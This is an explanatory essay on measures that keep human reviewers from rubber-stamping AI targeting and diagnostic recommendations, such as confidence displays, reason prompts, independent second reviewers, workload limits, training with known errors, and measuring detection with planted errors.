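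Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a display for doctors that shows the AI's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal helps only if high confidence goes with high accuracy. The experimental US Air Force system was overconfident, so it would have shown a reassuring colour for many of its mistakes. It is safer to display how often the software was right in tests under similar conditions.

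The evidence on whether such displays help is mixed. People using the rifle-mounted identification aid relied on it more appropriately when they knew its reliability, but Raees and Papangelis include displays of an AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect. The main drawback is the testing required, because engineers need separate figures for fog, darkness, jamming and unfamiliar terrain, and new ones whenever the software changes.

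### Reasons and second reviewers

Asking for a reason makes it harder to approve without thinking, but the question has to be a good one. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if one step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

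The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans. It did significantly better than the what-if group, but not significantly better than the group that answered no questions. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful, so armed forces should not choose a checking step based on which one operators prefer.

Reviewers who have to write a reason for their decision soon resort to stock phrases such as "meets criteria". A more useful prompt would require a fact that they have to look up, such as what shows that the building is in military use today. This takes longer, but it leaves a record that investigators can compare with the evidence.

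A second reviewer who does not know the first decision cannot copy it. If each reviewer catches 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly refuses 4% of correct ones, and either can block a strike, together they catch 84% of the wrong ones and refuse about 8% of the correct ones. These figures assume that the two err independently, so it would be better to give the second reviewer a different source of information.

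Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that helped. In Skitka's flight simulator, however, pairs did no better than individuals, though one member of each pair had other duties. Independent review roughly doubles the staff time. A force could limit it to strikes near civilians and a random sample of other strikes, so that first reviewers can't predict which of the others a colleague will check.

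### Fewer prompts and fewer cases per hour

Each added question leaves operators less attention for the others. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing steps made automation bias worse, and links this to "alert fatigue" among doctors. In the three-factor model of a confirmation prompt, removing unimportant prompts makes the operator more likely to look at the rest.

The drawback of prompting only for consequential actions is that someone must decide in advance which actions those are, and a dangerous action in the wrong category will go through without anyone seeing it. Designers therefore need an interlock or an automatic check for actions that no longer produce a prompt. Some actions, such as moving a camera, may need neither, but changing the area in which a drone may attack should still require approval.

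People also need breaks from checking. According to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*).

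Planners can calculate how many reviewers they need if they limit the number of cases each person reviews per hour. If each target takes ten minutes, one person can review six an hour, and 1,000 targets take about 167 hours. A team of seven, small for a planned campaign, could finish in four 12-hour days while spending only half their time at the screen. But the limit protects nobody if the system automatically approves the cases that reviewers don't reach. It also doesn't suit a ship's defence against missiles, because the crew can't control how many arrive at once.

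### Training with known machine errors

Crews learn little about a machine's mistakes if it is almost always right or if nobody tells them when it was wrong. Instructors can show crews years' worth of rare failures in a few days by replaying known errors and giving the correct answer after each decision. The Army could have done this with the Patriot errors found in earlier tests.

It is less clear how much training reduces automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cannot show that education explains the West Point cadets' better results, and experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Practice with feedback can also increase false alarms, as it did in visual-search experiments. Instructors therefore have to include many cases in which the machine is right, or trainees may just learn to refuse more often.

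Training also goes out of date. Puscas points out that when a system keeps learning, its operators need further training so that their expectations stay accurate. A software update might fix the errors that a crew has practised spotting and introduce new ones.

Operators sometimes need to be trained not to intervene. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. Kahn thinks armed forces are well placed to teach operators when to intervene and when not to, because they have far more control over their operators' training and procedures than a software company has over its customers.

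### How to measure a human check

To find out whether any of these changes works, an armed force has to know how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. It cannot work this out from approval rates alone. Decision times are also ambiguous, because an expert can spot an error in seconds and a distracted reviewer can take minutes, though a two-second review of a complicated target is suspicious.

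Planting errors is a direct way to measure how often people catch them. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of a small share of passengers' bags. When screeners press a button to report a threat, the system immediately tells them whether it was a planted image. If it was, they inspect the bag again with the planted image removed.

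Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted-image tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to find the real items. But on average they did better on the planted images, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

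The same method would work for a targeting team in training. For example, instructors could plant 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 and have the team review them all.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct recommendations | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The team caught 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, a detection rate of 60%. The approximate 95% margin of error is:

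1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 0.136

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Halving the margin would take four times as many planted errors. The formula also applies only if the errors are independent tests. If all 50 were variations on the same outdated-map error, the result would be little guide to how well the team catches other kinds of mistake.

The team also refused 38 of the 950 correct recommendations, or 4%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. This rate is needed to interpret the detection rate, because a team that refused everything would have a perfect detection rate. The airport data had no equivalent figure because the system did not record which of the screeners' other alarms were false.

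The overall approval rate was 93.2%. A team that refused 68 recommendations at random would have the same approval rate but catch only three or four of the 50 errors.

If errors are rarer in real operations, the team would stop fewer of them for each correct recommendation it refused. With 10 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would stop six errors and refuse about 40 correct recommendations. Its detection rate would probably fall too, because people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare.

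Comparing individuals takes more tests than judging a whole team. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the images were not too easy. Researchers recommend higher reliability for decisions that affect the screener, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching it took an average of 214 images.

### Time, detectable tests and pressure to approve

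The strongest practical objection is that a crew under attack does not have time for these measures. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. That is feasible for a list of buildings planners draw up over several days, but not for a missile that will arrive in a minute. Better training, clear notice of faulty equipment and limits set beforehand add little or no delay when a missile-defence crew fires.

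Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. About a third of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe or lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

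Obvious fakes can inflate a team's detection score considerably. If a team spots all of the 34% of planted errors that look false and 40% of the rest, it will score about 60%, although it would catch only 40% of real errors. Instructors can reduce this problem by using real past errors, changing the planted errors often, and checking whether people who did not write them can pick them out. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least a tenth of its images every year and ran covert tests with real objects.

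Armed forces should use planted errors only in exercises, on a copy of the system with no connection to weapons. An airport screener who misses a false bomb during live work only gets a lower score, but a false target in a live weapon system could lead to a real strike if the software failed to remove it.

A team that does well in a quiet classroom may approve more targets when a commander is demanding them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting. This could give a reviewer a good reason to refuse, but it could also leave a junior officer blamed for a pace someone else set. Naming the commander who set the pace would avoid that.

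Exercises can measure how pressure affects the detection of planted errors by giving some teams a quota and an impatient superior. If detection fell from 60% to 40%, with 50 planted errors in each condition, the margin of error on that difference would be about 19 percentage points, so the fall would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 200 in each, the margin would be under 10 points. The results should go to someone who can overrule the commander, because reviewers cannot solve the problem of a quota by paying closer attention.
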